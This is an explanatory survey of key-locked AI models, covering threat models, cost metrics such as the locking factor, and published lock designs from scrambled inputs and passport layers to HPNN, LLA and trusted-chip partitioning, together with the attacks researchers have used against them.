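# Key-locked AI models: weights meant to be useless without the owner's secret

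## What a thief of model weights holds, and what a lock must do

A trained AI model is a file, and anyone who copies the file can normally run it. A key-locked model is a neural network that its owner has altered so that it works properly only for someone who holds a secret. Researchers have built such models since about 2018. In some designs the secret is a key the user supplies with each input, or one that restores scrambled numbers inside the network. In others it is a small part of the network that never leaves a protected chip. Some related designs work only on data the owner has approved, and others run for everybody but are very expensive to retrain. Some owners want to protect an expensive product, and others worry that a stranger will retrain the model to produce deepfakes or to help with weapons.

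### Why a copied file works

A language model is a neural network that converts text into lists of numbers, multiplies them by large tables, applies simple fixed functions to the results, and repeats this through dozens of layers to produce a probability for every possible next fragment of text. The entries in those tables are the weights. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 1.54 billion of them. At the usual two bytes each, they take up about three gigabytes, roughly the size of a film.

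Running a model on an input, called inference, takes the weights and the list of operations to perform, called the architecture. The architecture is often no secret, because developers reuse a handful of designs that free software already implements. The multiplications give the same results on a thief's computer as on the owner's, and nothing in an ordinary weight file ties it to a machine or a person. Encrypting the file protects it in storage, but an ordinary processor needs the plain numbers to multiply with, so the unencrypted weights have to be somewhere in memory while the model runs.

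Training sets a model's weights. In each step, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error, works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to it, and nudges every weight in the direction that reduces it. Pretraining starts from random weights and takes an enormous number of these steps. Fine-tuning starts from a finished model and takes far fewer steps on a small set of examples, often at a tiny fraction of the original cost. It can teach the model a new task or remove a restriction that the developer trained in.

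Distillation is a third way to get a model. The distiller sends inputs to a working model, collects its outputs, and trains a new model to imitate them. This requires many correct answers but no access to the weights.

### Two kinds of thief

Some locks depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor where the hardware shields code and memory from the operating system, the user and the rest of the machine. Common TEEs such as Intel SGX and Arm TrustZone have little protected memory and compute far more slowly than a graphics processor (GPU), the chip that usually runs AI models. Designers therefore tend to keep a small part of the model inside the TEE, change the weights with a secret operation, and have the GPU do the heavy multiplications with the changed weights. These are called obfuscated weights. In the simplest case, the TEE multiplies the weights by 5 before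 releasing them. The GPU then returns results that are five times too large, and the TEE divides them by 5.

A thief of model weights has a copy of the weights as the owner stored or published them, and nothing else from the owner. The thief can read every number, run the model, change any weight and fine-tune the model on data from elsewhere. The thief lacks the key, the trusted chip if there is one, and any properly working copy to query. Someone who downloads an openly published model is in nearly the same position, except that the published model may work. *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker on open models as having full access to modify the weights.

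A thief with the device holds the machine on which the locked model runs. The model works on that machine, because the TEE holds the secret and uses it on request. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, give this thief the following powers:

- The thief records everything that passes between the TEE and the GPU, including the obfuscated weights. If the TEE changes its secret every few rounds, the thief collects several differently obfuscated versions of the same weights.
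- The thief queries the model and keeps its answers as labelled examples, typically fewer than 1% of the number in the owner's training set.
- The thief identifies the public relative, meaning the openly available model from which the owner fine-tuned the protected one, and uses its weights as a first guess at the hidden ones.

Zhou and colleagues also assume that the thief follows the protocol and only observes. A real device owner could interfere, for instance by sending the TEE false results and studying its response. Zhou and colleagues leave out attacks on the trusted hardware itself, which are a separate line of research.

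Test results for a lock depend on what the thief is assumed to have. A lock that makes the copied file useless on its own may still fail once the thief can compare the file with correct answers from the device. An attack that needs hundreds of those answers may be impossible for someone who only copied a disk.

### Everything known except the key

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. *Locking Pretrained Weights via Deep Low-Rank Residual Distillation* (Sakamoto, Ablin and colleagues, 2026) applies this principle to models. It assumes an attacker who has the published weights, knows exactly how the owner built the lock, and lacks only the owner's private information. An adaptive attacker uses that knowledge to design an attack for one particular lock. The assumption is realistic because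 researchers publish their methods, engineers change jobs, and an owner can replace a leaked key much more easily than a leaked design.

One of their examples fails the test. Many networks pass numbers from one layer to the next through a function called ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose the owner divides all the weights before a ReLU by 1,000 and multiplies all the weights after it by 1,000. The outputs do not change, but fine-tuning goes badly because the next layer magnifies every small adjustment to the first one a thousandfold. But a thief who knows the trick can find the owner's secret, the number 1,000, by comparing the size of the weights from layer to layer. The thief can then scale the weights back with almost no computation.

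Even if the weights don't reveal the secret, it must also be too long to guess. A key of 20 binary digits has about a million possible values. A thief who can test one per second on a single GPU would need about 290 GPU-hours to try them all.

Key length is still the smaller worry, because a thief can fine-tune a locked network until it works without ever looking for the key, whereas an encrypted message can be recovered only with its key. For that reason, papers mostly report how well the thief's model performs and what resources that took, rather than the number of possible keys.

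### Two baselines for accuracy

The working copy an attacker ends up with is called a surrogate, and its accuracy means little without a baseline. If a surrogate answers 80% of questions correctly, the lock might have leaked nearly everything, or the thief might have done as well without using the protected weights.

Zhou and colleagues, at Tsinghua University, compare the thief's surrogate model with two baselines. In the white-box baseline, which shows what theft yields without a lock, the attacker fine-tunes the plain weights on 1% of the task data. The black-box baseline assumes that the whole model sits inside the trusted execution environment (TEE), so the attacker can only fine-tune a related public model on the same 1% of data. A surrogate close to the white-box baseline means that the lock protected almost nothing, while one close to the black-box baseline means that the obfuscated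 weights gave the thief no measurable help.

They measured both on ten combinations of model and task, using one image classifier and three language models of up to 1.54 billion weights. With the plain weights (white-box), the average was 91.11%, which is 1.46 times the black-box average of 62.51%. They count a theft as successful if the surrogate comes within five percentage points of the original model.

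The gap varied considerably around these averages. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, the smaller of their two Qwen models, it was about 18 points on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and 43 points on SST-2, a test of whether a piece of text is positive or negative. The black-box accuracy on SST-2 was 51.17%, barely above chance. A thief who trained the public relative more carefully might well beat that, which would make the stolen weights less valuable than the gap suggests. Zhou and colleagues treat the black-box baseline as an empirical reference point and claim no formal guarantee for it. They also ran each combination only once.

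### The locking factor

Sakamoto and colleagues, who did their work at Apple, measure the price of an attack instead. They take a task and a target performance p, and ask how many GPU-hours an attacker must spend to bring a model to p by the cheapest route available. A lock has a locking factor κ (the Greek letter kappa), with κ greater than 1, if for every task and every target

C(locked → p) ≥ κ × C(unlocked → p),

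where C is that cheapest cost. They add a condition for usability: on every task, the locked model's error may exceed the original's by no more than a small tolerance. They put no ceiling on what the owner spends on locking, since the owner pays once. Their own lock, DLR-Lock, leaves the model usable by anyone and makes only further training expensive.

An invented example shows how the counting works. Suppose that fine-tuning the unlocked model to 80% accuracy on some task costs 100 GPU-hours. For the locked model the thief has these options:

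| Route to 80% accuracy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Fine-tune the locked model directly: three runs of 300 | 900 |
| Undo the lock (550), then fine-tune as usual (100) | 650 |
| Build an equivalent model from nothing | 40,000 |

The route that needs the least compute takes 650 GPU-hours, so κ can be at most 6.5. The direct route takes 900 instead of 300 because the thief needed three runs to find training settings that worked, and Sakamoto and colleagues count failed trials. They also point out a weakness in the ratio, which compares single jobs even though a thief who wants the model for ten tasks has to undo the lock only once. In the example, that thief uses 550 + 10 × 100 = 1,550 GPU-hours, against 1,000 for the unlocked model, so the ratio falls to 1.55. If the thief then posts the unlocked file online, everyone else can use the model with no more compute than if it had never been locked.

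The locking factor κ suits locks against retraining better than key locks, which spoil the model outright. An unlocked file already performs at its original level, so reaching that level takes no compute, and multiplying zero by κ still gives zero. If the thief wants no more than the original performance, a key lock that one GPU-hour of fine-tuning could undo would therefore satisfy the inequality for any κ. The useful figures for key locks are the GPU-hours needed to undo the lock, compared with what the thief would pay for a substitute, and the position of the surrogate between the two baselines. The usability condition also changes, because the model has to work well for the holder of the key and badly for everyone else.

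### The attacker whom no lock stops

Sakamoto and colleagues assume that the attacker's budget is far smaller than the cost of either pretraining or distilling an equivalent model. They put the two costs at the same order of magnitude and hold that no defence can withstand an attacker who can afford either. This seems unavoidable, since such an attacker can ignore the locked file and build a replacement. Rosati and colleagues exclude the same attackers. A lock can therefore only raise the cost of misuse towards the cost of a new model.

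For a large model that ceiling is high. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open model, in January 2026. The research institute Epoch AI estimates that training it took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. That is about four million GPU-hours if we assume each GPU sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it marks as speculative, is 11 times as large. Training also takes data and skilled staff, which a thief may find harder to obtain than computing time.

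Distillation limits a lock only if the thief can get correct outputs. Under DLR-Lock the thief can, because anyone can run the model normally. A thief who has just the files of a key-locked model may get only spoiled outputs, and a new model trained on those learns the same mistakes. That thief has to pretrain a new model, repair the file, or find a working copy elsewhere. A thief who has the device already has a working copy, but collecting enough outputs from one slow machine to distil a whole language model would take a long time.

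Owners who sell access to a model over the internet supply correct outputs to anyone who pays, however well they lock the weight file. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies described access through programming interfaces, cloud providers and gray-market proxies, which all let users query a working model without its weight file.

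### What the thief could have for free

A thief may also decide that the locked file is not worth the trouble, because developers publish the weights of good models for anyone to download. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It measures the lag on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, published on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6, which is between two closed models from November 2025, GPT-5.1 (149.7) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5).

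If that average holds, a lock on a general-purpose model achieves much of its purpose by delaying the thief four months, because by then a free model is about as good as the stolen one was on the day of the theft. This reasoning does not apply to a model fine-tuned on private data, such as a hospital's or a bank's records, because open models don't have access to that data. For such a model, the black-box baseline better indicates what the thief can do without the file.

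Four months may also be too low. On Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months in October 2026, and hacking is one reason someone might want a stolen model. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong by the people who run the WeirdML benchmark, compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot train towards, and concludes that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also describes an error that can make the gap look larger than it is. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, and a poorly hosted model scores lower than it should.

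The supply of free models depends on developers' willingness to publish them. In *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, Ding and Anderson reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had released the latest of its Qwen models without the weights, though Qwen is one of the most downloaded open families in the world. Tencent and Moonshot had reduced the offensive hacking abilities of their new models before release. China's Ministry of Commerce had drafted an export ban on AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, and the draft could also limit the deployment abroad of language models that count as "world-leading".

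## 2018 to 2021: networks trained to need a secret key

In the late 2010s, researchers who worried about stolen neural networks mostly studied watermarks. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights, or a set of odd answers to chosen inputs, that lets the owner prove where a copy came from. It doesn't stop a thief from using the copy. The survey *Turn Passive to Active* (2023) calls methods that restrict who can use a model "active protection", and one of the earliest such methods dates from 2018.

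Most of the early designs locked image classifiers, networks that assign each picture one label from a fixed list. The usual tests were CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which each have 50,000 tiny colour photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. Random guessing scores 10% on CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, and 1% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred.

These networks train quickly. Fan, Ng and Chan (2019) measured training speed on one GPU in *Rethinking Deep Neural Network Ownership Verification*, and at that speed their larger CIFAR-10 classifier trains in under two hours. A thief with the full training set would therefore have little reason to steal the model, and the tests below depend mostly on how much of that data the thief has.

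### Scrambled inputs

In 2018 Chen and Wu trained a network from scratch to predict correctly only if a separate secret module has first transformed the input. *AdvParams* (2021) proposes another lock and compares five designs, including Chen and Wu's. It reports accuracy of around 90% for authorised users under all five. Its own lock lowers unauthorised users' accuracy by up to 87.91 points, and it describes the loss under Chen and Wu's design as similar.

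AprilPyone MaungMaung and Hitoshi Kiya of Tokyo Metropolitan University tested the idea in more detail. They presented their first version in *Training DNN Model with Secret Key for Model Protection* (AprilPyone and Kiya, 2020) and extended it to larger images and more attacks in *A Protection Method of Trained CNN Model with Secret Key from Unauthorized Access* (MaungMaung and Kiya, 2021).

Their program cuts each picture into square blocks. A block of 4 by 4 pixels holds 48 numbers, since every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255. The key fixes what happens at each of the 48 positions, and every block gets the same treatment. They tried three operations, alone and combined:

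- Shuffling puts the 48 numbers in a secret order. There are 48! possible orders, or about 10⁶¹.
- Inversion uses a key of 48 bits. Where the bit is 1, the program replaces a value v with 255 − v. This gives 2⁴⁸ keys, about 280 trillion.
- Encryption also uses 48 bits, which mark the positions where a cipher replaces the value.

The owner trains an ordinary network on pictures transformed with a secret key, and an authorised user transforms each new picture with the same key. The network has no extra layers and runs at its usual speed. Some language models later used a similar lock, a password typed with the question.

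Inversion with 4-by-4 blocks gave these accuracies, with the wrong-key figures averaged over 1,000 random keys:

| Test | No lock | Right key | Wrong key |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 95.45% | 93.41% | 12.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.67% | 73.11% | 1.32% |
| ImageNet (1.28 million training photographs) | 73.70% | 72.63% | 0.68% |

With 2-by-2 blocks, inversion barely reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the key has only 12 bits, so a thief can try all 4,096 possibilities on a handful of labelled pictures. With 16-by-16 blocks, the key has 768 bits, but the network hardly depends on it. The classifier scored 92.68% with the right key and 88.27% with a wrong one.

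MaungMaung and Kiya also tested an attack in which a thief who has the files, knows the method and has some labelled pictures searches for the key. The search starts from a random key, swaps two of its entries, and keeps the swap if accuracy improves. On CIFAR-10, it reached 37.44% accuracy against inversion and 80.97% against encryption. It did better against encryption because the encrypted values carry almost no information, so the thief only has to find out which positions to ignore.

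The 37.44% probably understates what a thief could do. Swapping two bits of an inversion key never changes how many ones it contains, so a search that starts with the wrong number of ones cannot arrive at the right key. Flipping one bit at a time would avoid this. MaungMaung and Kiya found that a single wrong bit in an otherwise correct key lowers accuracy by 9.68 points on CIFAR-10, so large changes in accuracy can guide a search that gets close.

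### Passport layers

Fan and colleagues showed that anyone can forge a second watermark for a network that already has one, in under two minutes of computing and without the training data. Two parties can then both claim to own the model. To prevent this, Fan and colleagues made the network's accuracy depend on the proof of ownership, so the proof also serves as a key.

An image classifier slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the picture. Each filter produces a map of numbers, called a channel. A normalisation layer usually follows, which multiplies every channel by a scale γ (gamma) and adds a shift β (beta). Normally training sets γ and β and the file stores them with the other weights. In a passport layer, the network computes them afresh from the filter weights W and two secret arrays, the passports P_γ and P_β:

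γ = Avg(W ∗ P_γ)

β = Avg(W ∗ P_β)

output = γ × (W ∗ X) + β

Here X is the layer's normal input, ∗ means sliding the filters across an array, and Avg averages each resulting map. The user feeds the passport through the same filters as the picture. To make passports, Fan and colleagues ran 20 images through a trained network of the same architecture and picked one of the resulting arrays at random for each layer.

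They added a training penalty that forces each γ to take the sign the owner chooses. The signs can then encode text, with a 256-channel layer storing 256 bits, or 32 characters. A wrong sign inverts a channel, and accuracy collapsed in most of their networks once more than half of the signs were wrong.

Fan and colleagues describe three ways to use passports, and only one locks the model. In that one, the owner gives the passport to legitimate users, who need it for every prediction, and each prediction takes about 10% more computing time. In the other two, anyone can run the model, and the owner produces the passport only in a dispute. The locked version of ResNet-18, a common image classifier with 18 layers, scored 94.62% on CIFAR-10 with the right passport, against 94.85% for the normal network. On CIFAR-100 it scored 75.52%, against 76.25%. Random passports reduced accuracy to about 10%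 on CIFAR-10 and 1% on CIFAR-100, no better than guessing.

### A key bit for each neuron

The next idea came from chip design, where a company that sends a design to an outside factory may fear that the factory will make extra copies. In logic locking, the designer adds gates that depend on a secret key. *Logic Locking at the Frontiers of Machine Learning* (Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues, 2021) describes the simplest case, in which a gate on a wire takes one key bit. The gate passes the signal unchanged if the bit is correct and swaps 0s and 1s if it is wrong.

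Chakraborty, Mondal and Srivastava (2020), in *Hardware-Assisted Intellectual Property Protection of Deep Learning Models*, applied this to neural networks. They called the result a hardware-protected neural network, or HPNN. The owner picks some of the neurons, the units that each compute one number from the layer before, and gives each a key bit K. A protected neuron with weights A, bias b and input x computes

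z = (−1)^K × (A·x + b)

and passes z through the ReLU function, so a negative z becomes zero. The owner fixes the key before training, so the weights adapt to it. The owner can then publish the weights openly, while the key sits inside a chip that authorised users buy. Without the key, Chakraborty and colleagues report accuracy drops of 73.22 to 80.17% across several networks and datasets.

Take an invented neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5. For the input (3, 4) it computes 2×3 − 4 + 0.5 = 2.5. For the input (1, 4) it computes 2 − 4 + 0.5 = −1.5. The key bit decides which of the two inputs makes the neuron respond:

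| Input | Before the key | Output if K = 0 | Output if K = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| (1, 4) | −1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |

Suppose the owner trained the network with K = 1. A thief who runs the file on an ordinary GPU gets the K = 0 column, so the neuron responds to the wrong inputs. But the thief can get the K = 1 column without a special chip by changing the stored numbers to −2, 1 and −0.5. For (1, 4) the neuron then computes −2 + 4 − 0.5 = 1.5, and for (3, 4) it computes −2.5, which ReLU turns into 0.

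Each key bit amounts to choosing the sign of one neuron's incoming weights and bias. The published file contains the correct magnitude of every weight and lacks only one sign per protected neuron. With 1,000 protected neurons there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations of signs, too many to try one by one. But accuracy changes gradually as more signs become right, so a thief can use it to guide a search. The thief can also keep the wrong signs and fine-tune the weights to compensate.

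### Encrypting every weight

Deep-Lock, which Manaar Alam and colleagues published in August 2020, also hides the size of each weight. It expands one master key into a series of keys and uses them to encrypt every weight of a trained model with S-boxes, the tables that ciphers use to replace one byte with another. The owner doesn't have to retrain the model or change its architecture. Alam and colleagues report that the encrypted network withstands fine-tuning.

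That is plausible for a thief who has only the files. If the encryption is sound, the stolen weights look like random numbers, so fine-tuning them is the same as training from scratch. But a thief with the device can copy the decrypted weights from memory unless the hardware shields them. HPNN avoids this problem because the published weights never change; the chip flips the neuron's sum after the multiplication.

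### Retraining with part of the data

MaungMaung and Kiya tested what a thief gains by fine-tuning the locked classifier with a wrong key and some of the original training pictures. The thief made 30 passes over the pictures. The results for inversion with 4-by-4 blocks were:

| Training pictures the thief has | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.57% | 3.00% |
| 500 | 37.25% | 8.19% |
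| 1,000 | 47.41% | 11.57% |
| 10,000 | 87.06% | 60.70% |
| For comparison: right key, no fine-tuning | 93.41% | 73.11% |

MaungMaung and Kiya conclude that the lock is robust, because the thief never reaches the accuracy the right key gives. This seems too generous. With 10,000 pictures, a fifth of the training set, the thief's CIFAR-10 classifier comes within 6.4 points of the owner's accuracy, just outside the five points that Zhou and colleagues allow for a successful theft. It's also unclear how much the stolen weights helped, because MaungMaung and Kiya don't report the accuracy of a new network trained on the same 10,000 pictures. The results with up to 1,000 pictures are more encouraging for an owner whose data the thief cannot get.

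Another of their tests simulated a thief who wanted the model for a different task. They fine-tuned locked CIFAR-100 classifiers on CIFAR-10 for 25 passes over the data. An unlocked classifier reached 90.60% accuracy this way, compared with 83.52% for one locked by inversion and 71.10% for one that combined all three operations. The locks made the stolen models less useful, lowering accuracy by about 7 to 20 points, but the new classifiers were still usable.

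Chakraborty and colleagues assumed that a thief attacking HPNN would have a subset of the training data, and they also report that HPNN is robust to fine-tuning. According to the summary in *Evaluating the Security of Logic Locking on Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), fine-tuning from a random wrong key takes more computation than training a new model. If so, HPNN resists retraining as well as any lock can, since a thief can always train a new model instead. For an image classifier of this size, that still takes little computation, provided the thief has the data.

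Fan and colleagues also tested passports against an attacker with much more data, the entire original training set. The attacker kept the weights frozen and searched for values of γ and β that would restore accuracy. On CIFAR-10 the attack reached 84% accuracy with AlexNet, a smaller classifier, and 70% with ResNet-18. On CIFAR-100 it reached 44% and 35%. An attacker with that much data could have trained a better network, so the test mainly measures how hard γ and β are to find.

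The passport affects the network only through γ and β, two numbers per channel, so a thief doesn't need the passport itself. The AlexNet version has passports in three layers, with 384, 256 and 256 channels. That leaves only 1,792 hidden numbers, against about 2.5 million published weights. An attacker with some labelled pictures should be able to fit them.

The signs of the scales are probably the obstacle. Fan and colleagues explain that when a scale approaches zero, its channel stops contributing and training gets no more signal about which way to push the scale, so one that starts with the wrong sign tends to get stuck. At the computer vision conference CVPR in 2023, Yiming Chen and colleagues presented a way around this. They inserted a small block of new layers ahead of the scales and shifts, and trained that block instead of adjusting the scales and shifts directly. With less than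 10% of the training data, their forged passports came within two percentage points of the genuine ones. This is the clearest case of a thief with the files and modest data defeating an early design.

### Reading the key bits through the device

A thief who holds the device can attack HPNN more precisely. An attack by Li and colleagues at Northwestern University needs no training data, only the published weights and the chip's output scores for inputs the thief chooses. It exploits the corner at zero in the ReLU function to recover the key bits one at a time.

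The invented neuron with weights 2 and −1 and bias 0.5 shows how it works:

1. The thief looks for an input at which the neuron's sum is exactly zero, for example (1, 2.5), since 2 − 2.5 + 0.5 = 0. Flipping the sign of zero changes nothing, so the thief can find this point without knowing the key bit. In practice a program draws a random line through the space of inputs, finds two points on it where the sum has opposite signs, and narrows the gap by halving.
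2. The thief moves the input slightly, so that the sum rises to 0.02 while the sums of all other neurons in the layer stay the same. Finding that direction is a standard calculation with the known weights.
3. The thief sends both inputs to the chip. If K = 0, the neuron now passes on 0.02 and the final output changes a little. If K = 1, the sum becomes −0.02, ReLU returns zero as before, and the output stays the same.
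4. As a check, the thief moves the input the opposite way, which should give the opposite result.

Once the thief has all the signs in one layer, they can calculate the signs in the next, and so on to the end of the network. Step 2 can fail when a layer has more neurons than an earlier one, because there may be no change of input that moves one neuron alone. For the remaining bits, Li and colleagues replace each sign with a real number between −1 and 1, collect the chip's answers to random inputs, and train those numbers until the copy agrees with the chip. A checking procedure then corrects errors before the attack moves on.

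Li and colleagues conclude that HPNN and every variant of it they can foresee are insecure. Earlier attempts with genetic algorithms, which breed better keys from the best of a random batch, had achieved only low accuracy on HPNN. The new attack finds the correct key, which gives the thief an exact copy of the model. It doesn't help someone who has only the files, because every step that reveals a bit of the key needs an answer from a working chip.

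A thief with the device could also ignore the key and distil a new network by training it on the chip's outputs. *Preventing Distillation-based Attacks on Neural Network IP* (2022) raises this threat against locked neural-network hardware, and notes that knowing the architecture gives the thief a large head start. A key embedded in the weights is not safely hidden either. In *On the Difficulty of Hiding Keys in Neural Networks*, Pasquini (2020) studied a network that used a secret key to resist manipulated inputs, and extracted bits of the key with limited effort.

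### LLA: key bits inside a language model

The Northwestern group then designed its own lock for language models. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) first shows that HPNN hardly works on them. When the group flipped signs in four Minitron language models, with about four to eight billion weights each, performance fell only slightly in most settings. Large models tolerate a lot of damage, and the paper cites earlier work in which removing a quarter of the layers of the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 caused only a small loss.

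A transformer, the usual architecture for language models, is a stack of blocks. Each block contains a feed-forward part that expands its input into thousands of intermediate values and compresses them again. A few of these values are unusually large and disproportionately affect the output. LLA finds the first block where they appear, selects between 256 and 8,192 of the most influential intermediate neurons there, and shuffles their values in groups of 16. Other designs shuffle weights throughout the model and keep the order in a trusted chip, but LLA uses its whole key on these neurons.

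Shuffling alone would be weak, because a thief could find the few important neurons and try out their positions. LLA therefore mixes the values before it shuffles them. Suppose four neurons have the values 10, 2, 0 and 0, so that one dominates. The mixing step replaces each value with half the sum of all four, using different signs each time, and then flips some signs by a fixed pattern. This can give 6, −4, 6 and 4, where no single value stands out. The accelerator, the chip that runs the model, then puts them in the secret order. The published weights contain the reverse operations, so with the right key the block gets back 10, 2, 0 and 0. If the first two mixed values end up swapped, it gets 0, 2, −10 and 0. The large value has moved to a neuron that should have been zero, and its sign is wrong.

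In symbols, the ordinary feed-forward part computes

Y = σ(X W_up) W_down

where X is the input, W_up and W_down are tables of weights, and σ is a simple fixed function. LLA computes

Y = σ(X W_up P) R K (Kᵀ Rᵀ Pᵀ W_down).

P brings the selected neurons to the front, R mixes them, and K is the secret shuffle. A superscript T marks the reverse of an operation. The owner multiplies out the terms in brackets and publishes only the results, so a thief sees the mixing R but not K. With 2,048 protected neurons, the key is 7,168 bits long, and using it adds less than 0.1% to the computation.

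Without the key, all four models became unusable in every configuration. Li and colleagues then attacked the lock, both with and without access to a working device. Their strongest attack treats the secret order as a table of adjustable numbers, trains it to match the device's outputs, and rounds the result. They gave each attempt two hours on one workstation and reported the best of three. The attack returned at most 86% of the protected neurons to their original places when there were 256, and at most 38% when there were 8,192. When they replaced the shuffle with sign flips, as in HPNN, the same kind of attack recovered the entire key for one of the four models.

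These tests measure key recovery under a tight time limit. A thief after a model worth millions would spend more than two hours, and the results don't show how quickly the recovered share grows with time. Li and colleagues also argue that the lock resists attacks that read secrets from a chip's power use or timing, but they give no measurements.

Li and colleagues also argue, without figures, that fine-tuning with a wrong key can take more computation than training from scratch. This is hard to believe for LLA. In the smallest of the four models, the table W_down has 9,216 × 3,072 entries, about 28 million, or 0.7% of the model. The rest of the model is intact, and the table's entries are correct apart from the effects of the shuffle. A thief with the device could keep the rest of the model fixed and retrain only this table on the device's answers. Li and colleagues acknowledge a similar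 attack among their limitations, in which someone with enough computing power uses distillation to replace the whole protected block. They do not estimate how much that would take.

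## 2018 to 2024: keeping part of the network in a trusted chip

The most direct way to lock a model with a trusted execution environment (TEE) is to keep the whole model inside it. The weights are stored encrypted on disk, and the TEE decrypts them in its own memory, runs the network there and releases only the answers. A thief who copies the disk gets ciphertext, and even one who has the device can only query the model. TEEs in consumer devices of this period usually lacked the memory and speed for this, so researchers tried to secure the model by protecting only a small part of the network.

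### Memory and speed

Intel SGX, the TEE in many desktop processors, had 128 MB of reserved memory, and larger programs slowed severely because they had to keep swapping data in and out. *Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) ran into this limit with VGG16, an image classifier of about 500 MB. Phones had even less room. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) used a phone-like development board whose Arm TrustZone had 16 MB. On another board, which had 5 MB, the output layer of a classifier with 1,000 labels alone took up 4 MB.

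Speed was the other obstacle. Tramèr and Boneh reported that a GPU was at least 50 times as fast as SGX. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) compared the two on one desktop computer in *No Privacy Left Outside*. VGG16 classified 1.55 pictures per second inside SGX and 103 on the GPU. The paper treats 30 per second as the minimum for a real-time service. Newer TEEs such as Intel TDX can protect up to a terabyte of memory, but they still compute on ordinary processor cores, which are much slower than a GPU at this work.

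Nearly all of that work is multiplication by tables of weights, in what researchers call the linear layers. The simple fixed functions between them, such as ReLU, took about 1.5% of the computing time in VGG16. In MobileNets, a family of classifiers for phones, the linear layers hold about 95% of the weights and take 99% of the time, according to *ShadowNet* (2020). The natural split is to run the fixed functions in the TEE and the multiplications on the GPU. But the GPU needs weights to multiply with, and a thief with the device can read whatever the GPU reads.

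### Hiding the inputs

Slalom, by Tramèr and Boneh, addresses a related problem, which is how a server can process a customer's private data without seeing it and prove that it did the work correctly. The method relies on linearity, meaning that applying a linear layer to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the outputs.

For example, if a neuron has weights 2 and −1 and the private input is (3, 4), the correct output is 2×3 − 4 = 2. The TEE draws a random mask, say (10, 7), and computes the neuron's output for it in advance, 2×10 − 7 = 13. It adds the mask to the input and sends the GPU only the sum, (13, 11). The GPU returns 2×13 − 11 = 15, and the TEE subtracts 13 to get 2. In the real system, the numbers wrap around at a large prime, so a masked input looks completely random. Each mask can be used only once, because anyone who saw two inputs under the same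 mask could subtract one from the other and learn the difference between the original inputs.

The TEE also checks the GPU's results, using a method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977. Suppose a second neuron has weights 1 and 3 and gives 3 + 12 = 15 for the same input. The TEE has secretly chosen the multipliers 5 and 2 and combined the two neurons' weights in advance: 5×(2, −1) + 2×(1, 3) = (12, 1). When the GPU returns 2 and 15, the TEE computes 5×2 + 2×15 = 40. Applying the combined weights to the input also gives 12×3 + 1×4 = 40. If the GPU had returned 16 instead of 15, the first sum would have been 42 and the two would not have matched. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the check takes 2,000 multiplications, while computing the layer takes a million. With the settings Tramèr and Boneh chose, a dishonest GPU has less than one chance in 22 billion of getting a false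 result past the check in a 50-layer network.

Slalom ran 4 to 11 times as fast as the same network running entirely inside SGX, or 6 to 20 times as fast with the check but no masks. It does not protect the weights from theft, as Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge, because the GPU multiplies with the unencrypted weights. Later locks borrowed both the masks and the check, using the check to catch device owners who send the TEE false results.

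### Keeping some layers, or the largest weights

DarkneTZ keeps the last layers of a network in TrustZone, a trusted execution environment (TEE), and runs the earlier ones outside it. Mo and colleagues designed it against membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record, such as one patient's scan, was in the training data. The last layers reveal the most about membership. Hiding only the output layer of an AlexNet trained on CIFAR-100 cut the attack's precision from 84.7% to 51.1%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and added about 3% to the processor time for a prediction. When they put as many layers in the TEE as it could hold, a single prediction took up to ten times as long, largely because the device had to start the TEE and reserve its memory.

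Mo and colleagues did not test whether someone could steal the model. Two other designs keep different layers in the trusted chip. Serdab keeps the first few, and SOTER keeps a random selection and multiplies the weights of the others by a secret number.

Hou and colleagues (2022) split the network weight by weight. Their scheme, which Zhang and colleagues call Magnitude, keeps the 1% of weights furthest from zero in the TEE, together with the ReLU functions. The reasoning is that large weights influence the output most. A thief who copies the rest gets the correct values of 99% of the weights.

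### Altering a few hundred weights

*NNSplitter* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2023) changes a few of a model's weights and publishes the complete set. The TEE holds the true values and their positions. The method aims to do the most damage with the fewest changes, because each change takes up secure memory.

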